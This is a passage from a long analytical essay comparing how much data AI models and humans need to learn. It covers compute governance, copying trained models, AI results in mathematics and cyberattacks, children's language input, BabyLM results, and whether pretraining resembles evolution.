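Many proposals for governing AI rely on governments being able to find and inspect the vast data centres needed to train frontier models. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence, and knowing what runs in the big data centres would help only a little. He also doesn't see how governments could control the research, because he expects it to consist of small, openly published experiments. He worries that campaigns against language models may even help researchers looking for a replacement, who can present their work as the safer alternative. He expects little chance to practise on weaker systems of the same kind, so he wants safety researchers to prepare before the new method looks important.

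Knoche draws the opposite conclusion. Most known ways to learn more from less data work by using more computation on each example, and he thinks training a human-level system will take at least a thousand times the computation that the best gaming card can supply. Control of computing power would then remain effective. He is less sure about running such a system, because developers can often shrink a trained model to fit on cheap hardware. But he doubts that a copy on a gaming card could improve itself much, since continued learning would still take a lot of computation.

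Byrnes considers some of these known techniques irrelevant. Replaying old data or practising in a simulator lets a system learn more from each example, but he thinks the computation this takes is no guide to how much an undiscovered method would need. He also argues that controlling training is not enough, because even if only a few supervised companies could train such systems, someone would eventually leak a trained model, and others could adapt it with far less computation than it took to train.

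Knoche's minimum would not give governments much control either, because a thousand gaming cards cost only a couple of million dollars. His case therefore depends on the true requirement being well above that minimum. Requirements also fall over time, even without a new method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts that the computation needed to match a given capability will fall about twentyfold in the next year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold. If the central rate continued, the requirement would fall a thousandfold in a little over two years. At the slowest rate in that range, this would take about ten years. These rates apply to capabilities that leading models already have, so controlling computing power could still delay the first dangerous system, but would do less and less to stop others from matching it.

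If someone discovered a brain-like method, how much control remained would depend heavily on how much computation the brain performs. Byrnes picks values from within Carlsmith's ranges, but the full ranges put twenty years of brain activity at between 6 × 10^21 and 6 × 10^25 operations. A university department could afford the low figure, while the high one is three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

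## The view that the gap is mostly a matter of counting and no barrier to danger

Knoche disagrees with Bouchard and Byrnes, who both believe that today's AI lacks something fundamental. He attributes most of the gap in sample efficiency to unfair comparisons and argues that researchers already know roughly how to close much of the rest. He also thinks the gap would be no lasting protection, because AI could automate jobs quickly even if it stayed a hundred times less data-efficient than people.

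Someone who rejects Knoche's account of the gap can still accept this last point, because it depends on how cheaply developers can copy a trained system.

### Five sources of the gap

Knoche gives no single explanation, because he thinks the causes carry different weight in different comparisons.

People bring years of learning to every new task. Knoche describes a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours as fine-tuning after about two decades of pretraining, while the machine in such comparisons often starts from random parameters. He thinks this difference accounts for many of the most extreme ratios.

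Word counts also leave out what a child sees, hears and touches. Knoche argues that children learn most of a word's meaning from that experience and only then attach the word to it. A model trained only on text has to infer meaning from which words appear together.

Size also matters, because larger models generally need less data to reach a given level of performance, and by Knoche's rough count the brain is much larger than any current model. He thinks size is especially important for self-driving cars, because their software has to fit on a computer inside the car.

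People can also imagine the result of an action before trying it. Knoche thinks that the brain learns a world model and practises inside it, and that developers have not yet given language models a general equivalent.

The last factor is that developers have had little financial reason to economise on data, because internet text has been so plentiful that adding more was usually cheaper than extracting more from each page. Today's models may therefore be much less sample-efficient than known methods could make them if data were scarce.

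Only the unequal starting points and the missing sensory data are strictly matters of counting. A small model that cannot plan needs more data no matter how anyone counts it. For this part of the gap, Knoche claims that the causes are familiar and the remedies mostly exist in some form. That is a prediction about engineering, and it is less certain than a correction to how the data is counted.

Correcting an estimate of how much an AI practised can shrink the gap considerably and still leave it large. Bouchard put AlphaStar's practice at 60,000 years of StarCraft II. Knoche calculated about 13,300 years from the published training details, which were twelve groups of machines, each generating about 25,000 new steps of play per second for 44 days, with 0.369 seconds of game time per step. That is less than a quarter of Bouchard's figure but still nearly 600 times the 23 years that Bouchard's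 imaginary professional spent practising.

Byrnes proposed a fairer way to compare self-driving algorithms with people. A general learning algorithm would first spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and would then take 30 hours of driving lessons. Byrnes said that no existing algorithm would drive like a person after this training. He argued that if one could, car companies would have used it, because it would be far easier than what they do now.

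Knoche conceded that a few ideas are missing, especially for training world models that help a system learn in new settings. But he saw a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a system that plans inside a learned world model, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has built such a system, so his estimate is a guess. If he means two years of continuous driving, that is about 17,500 hours, which is far less than a teenager has lived but nearly 600 times the thirty hours the teenager spends behind the wheel.

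### Learning once and copying

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses a thought experiment to show why inefficient learning may not matter commercially. Suppose a person had to read all the public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, to become a competent programmer. Patel writes that training that person would make no sense, because it would take up much of a lifetime and the graduate could still work on only one project at a time. But a developer can train a model on all that code and then run as many copies as the hardware allows.

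As an example with invented numbers, suppose that training one person in a skill costs $50,000 and teaching a model the same skill costs 10,000 times as much, or $500 million. Every copy of the model then has the skill, so the cost is spread across all the copies.

| Copies in use (invented) | Training cost per copy | Compared with training a person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5 million | 100 times as much |
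| 10,000 | $50,000 | The same |
| 1,000,000 | $500 | One hundredth |

The copies also need computers to run on, so the full comparison is between the cost of a person's wages and training and the cost of running a copy plus its share of the model's training. Knoche concludes that people keep a secure economic niche only in work where automation would cost more than the wages it would save and where workers must adapt faster than developers can train a model or the model can learn in context.

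Retraining can be affordable even when a job keeps changing. If the invented job changed so completely every month that the developer had to repeat the whole $500 million of training, it would spend $6 billion a year. That is $6,000 a year for each of a million copies, which many employers would pay. The delay is a harder problem, because the developer has to collect examples of the changed work before training on them, and all million copies do the job badly until they are retrained.

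The copying argument describes a possibility that has not yet been realized on a large scale in the wider economy. The writer Benjamin Todd notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI had not had large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026. This may be because companies are slow to adopt AI, or because much ordinary work is less repetitive than it looks.

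The economics are more worrying for misuse. A criminal who downloads an openly available model, or buys stolen access to a private one, pays to run the model but not to train it, however inefficient the training was.

### The record in mathematics

According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), AI alone or people with heavy AI assistance solved dozens of open problems in mathematics in a few months of late 2026. djbinder sees no precedent for this in the history of science. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

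Few people predicted this. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. His forecast was more optimistic than most, yet models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million dollars each, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these problems, about the equations of fluid flow, and a solution to another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed two months later.

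Todd says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Someone who reasoned from how much data models need would have expected the same, since a system that learns only by absorbing examples should do poorly where no example of the answer exists. Models went on to produce new insights even though, as Patel observed in June, there was no clear sign that they had become much more efficient learners.

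The models had a great deal of human work to start from, however. Frank (2026) points out in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* that people gave the models both the problems and the history of earlier attempts. Mathematicians have written down their methods and results for centuries, so the field suits a learner that needs a lot of text. We can therefore infer little from these results about how a model would do in a field with almost no literature.

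Failure in mathematics also does little harm. In October 2026, OpenAI published a model's results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Of the 372, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The model produced no result on more than nine in ten of the problems it tried, but those failures harmed nobody. OpenAI also withdrew three of the proofs and had to repair 14 others, which is normal in research mathematics.

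The failures were cheap as well as harmless. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, the true cost per result was around ten times higher, which is still small compared with the years that mathematicians had spent on some of these problems. A success rate below one in ten would be disastrous in surgery or war, where failed attempts can't be discarded.

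Skill at proofs also doesn't translate directly into power over the world. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. But he expects practical uses to follow once people understand the new ideas, and notes that people could also hand that job to AI.

### The record in hacking

Hacking provides more direct evidence about danger. Through the summer of 2026, AI was finding software flaws faster than attackers were using them. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* showed that databases of known flaws were growing much faster than databases of flaws that attackers had exploited. By November, the project that maintains the core of Linux, an operating system that much of the internet runs on, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented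 rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that officials had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using AI agents inside software that security professionals had built to test their own defences. The agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, adjust as soon as an attempt fails, and cost little to run. Attackers combine them with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers, so they benefit from expensive training that somebody else paid for.

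The attacks exploited no new weaknesses. According to the NCSC, the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacks, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. But an agent can now find in minutes an exposed key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

This is close to what the copying argument predicts. The same outdated software and careless mistakes exist in thousands of organisations, so a skill that a model learns once is useful many times. Hacking also shares the features that made mathematics suitable for AI. There is plenty of written material to learn from, and an attacker finds out immediately whether an attempt to break in has worked and usually loses little if it fails. The attacks show that a system that needs a lot of data to learn can do harm at scale, but not that it could outwit defenders who had fixed the familiar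 weaknesses. However, NCSC's next warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), suggests that the autumn's attacks are a poor guide to what AI will be able to do.

### Work that does not repeat

Copying a model helps only when many situations call for the same skill. Adversaries change their tactics, a crisis may have no close precedent, and a new field starts without a body of examples. A developer cannot prepare for these by paying for more training, because the necessary data does not exist yet. Copying can also be a weakness, because a million copies of one model have the same blind spots, and an opponent who learns to beat one can beat them all. Top StarCraft players suspected that this had happened to AlphaStar.

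This objection identifies the main gap in the argument that copying leads to danger. It also fits the hacking record, since the agents succeeded against familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC says their attacks are easy to detect. Defenders who notice an attack can change the defenses the attacker faces next.

But the objection is too strong if it means that AI can do only what someone has done before. Research mathematicians prove new theorems using techniques and ways of breaking up problems that recur from one proof to the next. An unprecedented crisis can likewise consist largely of familiar steps. An attack that shut down a country's hospitals might be the first of its kind but involve only the sorts of break-ins that happen every week.

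Mathematics had an easy way to find out which combination of steps works, which many crises lack. In a war or a financial panic, a wrong move can be irreversible, and no program can check a plan in advance. Knoche also expects AI to remain uneven, but for a different reason. The components it lacks, such as world models and continual learning, generally take extra computation to add and scale up. He thinks this might help safety somewhat, since superhuman programmers could arrive well before agents with a lasting memory of their own experiences. But he does not expect the unevenness to hold back automation or dangerous capabilities for long.

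Large numbers of copies could also make up for slow learning by gathering experience in parallel. A million copies that each work for one hour collect about 114 years of experience. If a developer can score the results and train on them, even a very inefficient learner might adapt to a change within days. A criminal group could similarly try new methods of fraud or break-in on thousands of targets and keep whatever worked. But in a struggle for control of a single government, all the copies would face the same situation, and a failed first attempt might put everyone else on guard.

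## How much data a person receives while growing up

We can use arithmetic to test part of Knoche's complaint about unfair counting. A frontier model trains on tens or hundreds of thousands of times as many words as a person receives while growing up, but if we also count what the eyes send to the brain, the person may receive more data than the model.

### Words

Nobody has recorded every word a person hears from birth to adulthood, so researchers record a sample of hours and extrapolate. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) sets a soft upper limit of about a million words a month heard from the people around a child. That is 60 million words by age 5 and about 200 million by age 20. Reading two or three books a week, at 100,000 words each, adds more than 10 million words a year and could bring the total by age 20 to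 400 million. Children who grow up with little talk around them may hear only a tenth as much. Frank's lower bounds, without reading, are 6 million words by age 5 and 30 million by age 20.

Other estimates for young children fall inside this range. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of all-day recordings that implies 10 to 35 million words by age 5, and an older study of families at home that implies 15 to 55 million.

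In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel bases his figure of 200 million words on an average of 2,000 words an hour, heard or seen. For someone awake 16 hours a day, that is nearly a million words a month, which is about Frank's upper limit for speech. Many people probably receive less.

The table divides two sizes of training set by three of Frank's totals, treating a token as a word.

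| Words received by age 20 | 10 trillion tokens is | 100 trillion tokens is |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million (little talk, no reading) | 330,000 times as much | 3.3 million times as much |
| 200 million (a lot of talk) | 50,000 times as much | 500,000 times as much |
| 400 million (a lot of talk and heavy reading) | 25,000 times as much | 250,000 times as much |

Tokens are shorter than words, so the true ratios are about a quarter lower. Patel's figure of "close to a million fold" is at the top of the range. It holds only if the training set has 200 trillion tokens or a person receives far fewer words than he assumes.

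### What the eyes send to the brain

Language is a small part of what a child takes in. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated how much a four-year-old has seen. He assumed 16,000 waking hours and optic nerves that carry 20 million bytes per second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes per second ≈ 10^15 bytes

He compared this with a training set of 10 trillion tokens, which is about 2 × 10^13 bytes and would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. By this count, a four-year-old has received about fifty times as much data as a model trained on that set.

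The weakest number is the 20 million bytes per second. The two optic nerves contain about two million fibres, so each fibre would have to carry 10 bytes, or 80 bits, per second. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, measured a much lower rate. They showed films of natural scenes to guinea-pig retinas and recorded the signals of the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each cell sent 6 to 13 bits per second on average, depending on its type. The animal's 100,000 or so fibres together carried about 875,000 bits per second. A human eye has about a million fibres, so at the same rate per fibre it would send roughly 10 million bits per second.

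Knoche used this result to redo the estimate up to age 12:

1.2 × 10^7 bits per second × 2 × 10^8 waking seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

He assumed 10 million bits per second for one eye and added only a fifth more for the other, because the two see nearly the same scene. His count of waking seconds works out to a little under 13 hours a day. For the text, he used 40 trillion tokens, about the most that any developer of an open model has disclosed. He counted four bits per token, assuming that a token has four characters and that each character carries about one bit that a good predictor could not have guessed. That gives 1.6 × 10^14 bits, so the child has received about 15 times as much information as the text contains.

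LeCun has also lowered his estimate. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he now puts a four-year-old's visual data at about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as all the text on the internet. Over 16,000 hours, that is 14 million bits per second, close to Knoche's rate.

Two assumptions behind the factor of 15 are uncertain, but neither is likely to change the result tenfold. Human fibres may carry somewhat more or less information than a guinea pig's, and the allowance for the second eye is a guess. Koch and colleagues' total is also too high by an unknown amount, because they treated every cell as an independent channel even though the signals from neighbouring cells partly repeat each other.

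Redundancy over longer periods is a bigger problem. Knoche's figure for text leaves out whatever a good predictor could have guessed from the preceding words, but his figure for vision leaves out much less of what is predictable. A child sees the same kitchen every morning for years, and the optic nerve sends the scene again each time, even when there is little left to learn from it. Knoche acknowledges that he did not correct for this. If he treated vision the same way as text, the child's lead would shrink and might disappear.

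The brain discards most of what reaches the eye. *The restless brain*, a neuroscience article, gives data rates for several stages of vision. The table multiplies each rate by the same 2 × 10^8 waking seconds and compares each total with the 40 trillion tokens of text.

| Where one counts | Bits per second | Child's total by age 12, compared with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina | 10^10 | 12,500 times as much |
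| Optic nerves, Knoche's figure | 1.2 × 10^7 | 15 times as much |
| Optic nerves, *The restless brain* | 10^6 | About the same |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10^4 | One eightieth |
| Conscious awareness | 100 or fewer | One eight-thousandth or less |

Nobody knows which row matters for learning. The figure in the first row is surely too high, because the brain cannot learn from detail that never leaves the eye. The figure in the last is probably too low, because people learn a great deal without noticing it. Someone can therefore argue that a child receives more data than a language model, or less, by choosing where to count.

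Patel prefers to convert sensory experience into tokens. He guesses that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions of them by adulthood, but does not explain the conversion. If the number were 100 billion, a training set of 10 trillion tokens would still be a hundred times larger.

### Growing up without sight or hearing

Byrnes pointed out to Knoche that people blind from birth, and deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except where a task needs the missing sense. If people learned efficiently because they see so much, people born blind should learn far less well. Patel makes the same argument about blind and deaf people. Neither gives a source, but research on language supports them on blindness. Yang and colleagues cite work on blind children as evidence that a child can acquire language normally without visual input.

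How much this weakens Knoche's argument depends on how much data the other senses carry. Byrnes recalled, without checking, that vision makes up more than 99% of the sensory data. If so, a child blind from birth receives less than 2.4 × 10^13 bits by age 12, about a seventh of what the text contains. But Knoche guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of one's own movements may together carry as much as vision. In that case, a blind child loses half the data but still receives about 15 times as much as the text contains.

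Deafblind people would be a stricter test, but many could see or hear when very young. Helen Keller, the best-known example, could see and hear until she was 19 months old.

Patel also argues that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and still develop full general intelligence. The number is doubtful, because a deaf child whose parents sign may receive as much language as a hearing child. Frank's lower bound is safer evidence for the point, since children who hear a tenth as much language as others can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

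A blind child's experience still differs from a file of text, because the child handles objects, decides where to go, and gets answers from people who adjust their speech to what the child understands. Frank lists this kind of social exchange among the possible reasons for human efficiency, alongside sensory experience and innate knowledge. The evidence from blindness therefore counts against the volume of visual data as the explanation, but the kind of experience a child has could still matter.

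Many AI systems also learn from images and video. Byrnes argued that anyone who counts visual data for the child must count it for the model too. Developers seldom publish how much they use, but in robotics, data about sight and movement has not been enough to make machines learn like children. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, and robots trained on them still cannot do complex, open-ended work. A 12-year-old has been awake for only about 55,000 hours. The comparison favours the child in one respect, because a child can choose what to try next, whereas a robot trained on recordings depends on what somebody else chose to demonstrate.

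### What models learn from a child's share of words

Developers may train a model on far more data than it needs for any particular ability, so the size of its training set is a poor measure of sample efficiency. GPT-3 trained on half a trillion tokens. Today's models train on at least twenty times as much, which makes them look at least twenty times less efficient by this measure, although they can do far more. A better test is to give a model about as many words as a child receives and see what it learns.

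The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, has entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a smaller division. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the first round's winners beat Llama 2, a Meta model trained on far more text, on the contest's tests.

One of those tests, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports best scores of 81% for a model trained on 10 million words and 86% for one trained on 100 million. Individual adults score about 90%. Ten times as much text adds only five points, so most of the learning happens within the first 10 million words.

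A model trained on as many words as a child hears comes close to an adult on common grammar. But its training differs from childhood in ways that probably help it. Developers let the model go through the text up to ten times, so 100 million words can become a billion words of practice, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organisers of the early rounds defended repetition by arguing that people can return to their memories, but Bazin and colleagues reply that the organisers never justified this comparison. The text is also unlike what most children hear. Only about a tenth of the words in the second-round winner's training text came from conversations with children.

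Models trained on 4.3 million words of such conversations got the same score on BLiMP as models trained on 4.3 million words of encyclopedia articles. Bazin and colleagues infer that children and language models learn in different ways, because a good model of a child ought to benefit from the kind of language a child hears. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a transcript leaves out the gestures and visible objects that accompany the words, and those may be what makes the conversations useful to a child.

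The small models do much worse on tasks other than grammar. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the grammar test BLiMP, but that all fell short of people on tests of language understanding. In another study it describes, models trained on 100 million words were far worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, such as being relevant and truthful.

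The organisers had hoped to test the models by putting instructions in a prompt, but they still had to train them separately for some tasks because in-context learning does not emerge reliably from so little text. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism behind in-context learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is more than ten times the language a person receives by age 20, and much more than a child has heard by the age when board games become easy to learn.

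The 2025 round also tested two possible explanations for the human advantage. In one division, models could learn from images as well as text. The only entry did worse than the organisers' baseline models. The organisers think they may be partly to blame, because they supplied images in a processed form that is hard to work with. In another division, a larger model gave the small one feedback on its writing, somewhat as an adult might respond to a child. These models generally did worse than those that simply trained on up to 100 million words of text. Children may still depend on sight and conversation, but developers have not found a way to use either to close the gap.

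In the 2025 BabyLM contest, no new entry in the main 100-million-word division beat the previous year's winning design. The 2026 round added a multilingual division in English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

### Grammar that children seldom hear

BLiMP mostly covers constructions that are common in any large body of text. Yang and colleagues studied rarer ones, which linguists have long used to argue that children could not learn grammar from what they hear alone. One example is binding, which governs whom a word such as "herself" can refer to. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", "herself" must refer to the girl, and replacing it with "himself" to mean the boy is ungrammatical. Fewer than one in a thousand sentences in the researchers' training data could serve as direct evidence for this rule.

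They trained several kinds of model on 10 to 100 million words. In the training sets of up to 50 million words, about three-quarters of the words were transcribed speech and the rest were simple written text. The next table compares the models' scores on binding with children's scores from an earlier study. The children's word counts are based on Frank's upper limit of a million words a month.

| Learner | Language received | Score on binding |
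|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10 million words | 53% |
| Transformer | 30 million words | 57% |
| Transformer | 100 million words | 73% |
| LSTM, an older kind of network | 100 million words | 76% |
| GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model | Roughly 7 billion words | 78% |
| Children aged 4 to 4½ | At most about 50 million words | 58% |
| Children aged 6 to 6½ | At most about 75 million words | 89% |

The transformer trained on 30 million words did about as well as the four-year-olds. Another 70 million words raised its score by 16 points. Children's scores rose about twice as much in two years, while they heard at most about 25 million more words.

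This is the best evidence here that models learn less from each extra word, but Yang and colleagues say that the models' scores can't be compared directly with the children's because the tasks differ. A model's score is based on the probabilities it gives to two sentences, whereas children in studies of this kind act out a sentence or produce one. A four-year-old might also know the rule but lose track of the task, in which case some of the improvement by age six would come from better attention.

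Other constructions gave different results. To turn "The man who is tall will leave" into a question, a speaker has to move "will", although "is" comes first. The transformer still performed at chance on such questions after 100 million words, while children improve from 38% to 80% between the ages of about three and six. But the same transformer scored 92% on judging when "want to" can become "wanna". GPT-2, which was trained on roughly seventy times as much text, scored only 44%, probably because most of that text was formal writing in which "wanna" hardly appears.

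No single ratio can describe these results, because the right kind of text can help a model more than a much larger amount of the wrong kind. Newer models show that a language model can learn the rare constructions. GPT-5.4, which Yang and colleagues used to check their test, scored above 90% on every construction, but its developer trained it on far more text than any child could hear.

### What the ratio leaves out

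A comparison of total data counts only how much a learner receives, not how much it learns. A frontier model learns dozens of languages and more medicine, law and programming than anyone has time to study. Dividing the model's data by a person's therefore compares the amounts of data used to learn very different things.

The languages explain little of the difference. A learner that needed 100 million words for each of 45 languages would need 4.5 billion words in total, less than a two-thousandth of a training set of 10 trillion tokens. Facts could explain much more, because even a perfect learner has to come across an arbitrary fact, such as the date of a minor battle or the side effects of a drug, at least once. Nobody has worked out how much of a frontier training set is needed to cover such facts and how much only makes up for slow learning.

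But the BabyLM models still have more trouble than children with rare grammar and ordinary conversation, even though they train on about as many words as a child hears and go through them several times. Breadth of knowledge can't explain this gap, because the models have learned less about the world than a six-year-old has. At least part of the gap must therefore come from how these models learn, or from something children have besides words, perhaps from birth.

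## Whether pretraining does the work that evolution did for humans

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, while a new language model starts with random parameters. Many people therefore think it is unfair to compare a model's training data with what one person hears and reads while growing up. They argue that pretraining has to supply what people get from both evolution and childhood, so it should be compared with both.

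The argument assumes that people are born with a strong prior about the world, that this prior came from their ancestors' experience, and that a model has to learn something equivalent from its training data. If so, much of that data supplies what people inherit, and we can't tell much about how well models learn by comparing the total amount of data they need with the amount a person needs. The main problem with this argument is that a genome can pass on only a little information.

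### Versions of the analogy

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, goes further and excludes childhood learning from the comparison with pretraining. He matches gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, with evolution, because both are slow, compress a vast amount of experience, and can lose old abilities while gaining new ones. He matches in-context learning with everything a person learns in a lifetime, because both take in a stream of experience and can pick up a skill from a few examples. On this view, one should compare a person with a model that is reading a prompt, and the trillions of pretraining tokens are not evidence that the model learns inefficiently.

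In a footnote, Buckman concedes two weaknesses in the analogy. Models already have more parameters than human DNA could hold, and a model at the start of a conversation, which corresponds to birth, is far more capable than a baby.

Three AI researchers have discussed the idea in interviews with Patel, and none of them treats pretraining as a close match for evolution. In *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, says that a zebra can run within minutes of its birth, so evolution must build in a great deal. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a useful starting point when nobody can rerun evolution itself. Karpathy says that pretraining both fills the model with knowledge and forms the internal circuits that let it learn in context. Only the in-context learning resembles a general ability to learn, and he suspects that the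 knowledge interferes with it.

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that he saw no human analogue to pretraining. When Patel suggested childhood and evolution, Sutskever granted some similarity to both. But he said that a 15-year-old, who has seen a tiny fraction of the data, knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply. He also thought evolution might supply something that is hard to get from text. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that inherited emotions may help people judge how well they are doing before they see the final result.

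In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that pretraining falls between human evolution and human learning, and that in-context learning falls between long-term and short-term human learning. He called the difference in sample efficiency a genuine puzzle, but guessed that it doesn't matter.

All of these versions are hard to quantify, because nobody knows how to count evolution's data. If everything that every ancestor saw and felt counts, the total would be far larger than any training set, and evolution was a far less efficient learner than any language model. But natural selection acts only on who survived and reproduced, so a lifetime of experience contributes very little information to the genes of later generations. By contrast, Pope estimates in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that a brain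 updates itself about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, assuming only two updates per second. Evolution therefore had much less data than the analogy suggests if only births and deaths count.

### What fits in a genome

Patel's main objection is that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained model. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, which counts a full byte for each base pair. There are only four possibilities at each position, so two bits are enough. For the model, *The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes about 5 trillion parameters, and each usually takes two bytes:

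Genome: 3.1 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits, or about 0.78 gigabytes

Model: 5 trillion parameters × 2 bytes = 10 trillion bytes, or 10,000 gigabytes

The model is about 13,000 times as large as the genome. Patel puts the number of synapses in the brain at 100 trillion, so the genome has at most about one bit for every 16,000 synapses, and it also has to describe the rest of the body.

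Evolution therefore cannot have stored a brain's worth of trained connections, so the analogy fails if DNA is taken literally to correspond to a model's parameters. The essay *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* proposed that correspondence. A commenter replied with the genome argument and guessed that 99.9% of the information in a person's synapses comes from their own life. The essay's author then withdrew most of the proposal.

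The calculation does allow for some ready-made circuits. At two bytes per connection, 0.78 gigabytes could specify nearly 400 million connections exactly, which is far too few for a brain but enough for a small network. Karpathy's zebra must be born with something of the kind.

More importantly, a short description can produce a strong prior. The essay makes this point even while conceding the rest, noting that a few lines in a high-level programming language can expand into a very long program. Convolutional networks, for example, don't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each part of an image, because one short instruction has them reuse the same feature detectors throughout.

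A small amount of information can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. In the learning-theory example in the first section, the learner needed about a fortieth as many examples when its list of candidate rules shrank from 2^1000 to 2^20. If the longer list is divided into numbered blocks of 2^20 rules each, writing down the number of the right block takes 980 bits, or about 123 bytes. A genome has room for six million numbers of that length, so its size sets no useful limit on how much data evolution could save a learner, provided that evolution found the right few bytes.

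### Evolution as the writer of the code

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes instead compares evolution to the engineers, the genome to the program they write, a person's lifetime learning to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained model. Under this analogy, a training run corresponds to one human life, so it is fair to compare the total data used in each.

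His reason is that automated search works well for programs like image classifiers, which are very complicated but take little compute to run millions of times. It is less suited to learning methods, which rest on a few simple principles but can occupy a supercomputer for weeks in a single test. People have therefore designed learning methods themselves, including every part of AlphaStar's except perhaps some numerical settings. Byrnes acknowledges GPT-3 as a partial exception, since its training produced a system that learns in context, but he doubts that this is the right kind of learning for human-level AI.

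Byrnes was predicting how people will build such AI, so his essay isn't direct evidence about why humans need so little data. But it corrects the claim that a new network inherits almost nothing. The network inherits its design, which took decades of research. That design fits in a few thousand bytes of code, though, and a genome has room for far more. Evolution may simply have produced better code. In that case, humans inherited a better learning method, and people who credit "evolution" may not disagree with people who credit "a better algorithm".

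Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who used to work at Google DeepMind, told Patel in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025) that AI developers have neglected the question of what a system is trained to do, and that they favour mathematically simple goals, such as predicting the next token. He suspects that the better code contains many specialised goals that evolution gave the brain, which switch on at different ages and in different regions and so form a kind of curriculum. He relies on a theory by Byrnes, summarised in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, that one part of the brain learns from experience and a second, mostly hardwired part sets the goals and rewards that shape this learning.

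Marblestone illustrates the theory with spiders. An innate circuit detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body, and the person flinches. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch from whatever the person is perceiving or thinking. Soon the word "spider" is enough to trigger the flinch, though the genome could not have encoded a response to that word. A crude innate rule can so guide learning about things that did not exist when it evolved. Such rules also take up little space in the genome. Patel compares each to a line of code, and a genome could easily hold thousands.

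Some evidence supports this picture. Researchers have mapped the cell types of the mouse brain, and Marblestone says they found far more types in the regions he thinks set the rewards than in the cortex. A circuit that works without any learning probably needs cells that recognise one another chemically, so one would expect innate wiring to involve many cell types. But we cannot tell from a count of cell types whether innate rewards make learning faster, or by how much. According to Knoche, Byrnes himself doubts that the rewards explain much of human sample efficiency.

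Knoche finds better evidence in machines that are rewarded for curiosity, meaning for reaching new situations. With the help of such rewards, Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to do many things right before scoring any points. Curiosity is simple enough for developers to write down. Knoche expects other human drives to be much harder to reproduce, because selection tuned them over hundreds of millions of years, with each life counting as a single trial.

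### Taking prior knowledge away from people

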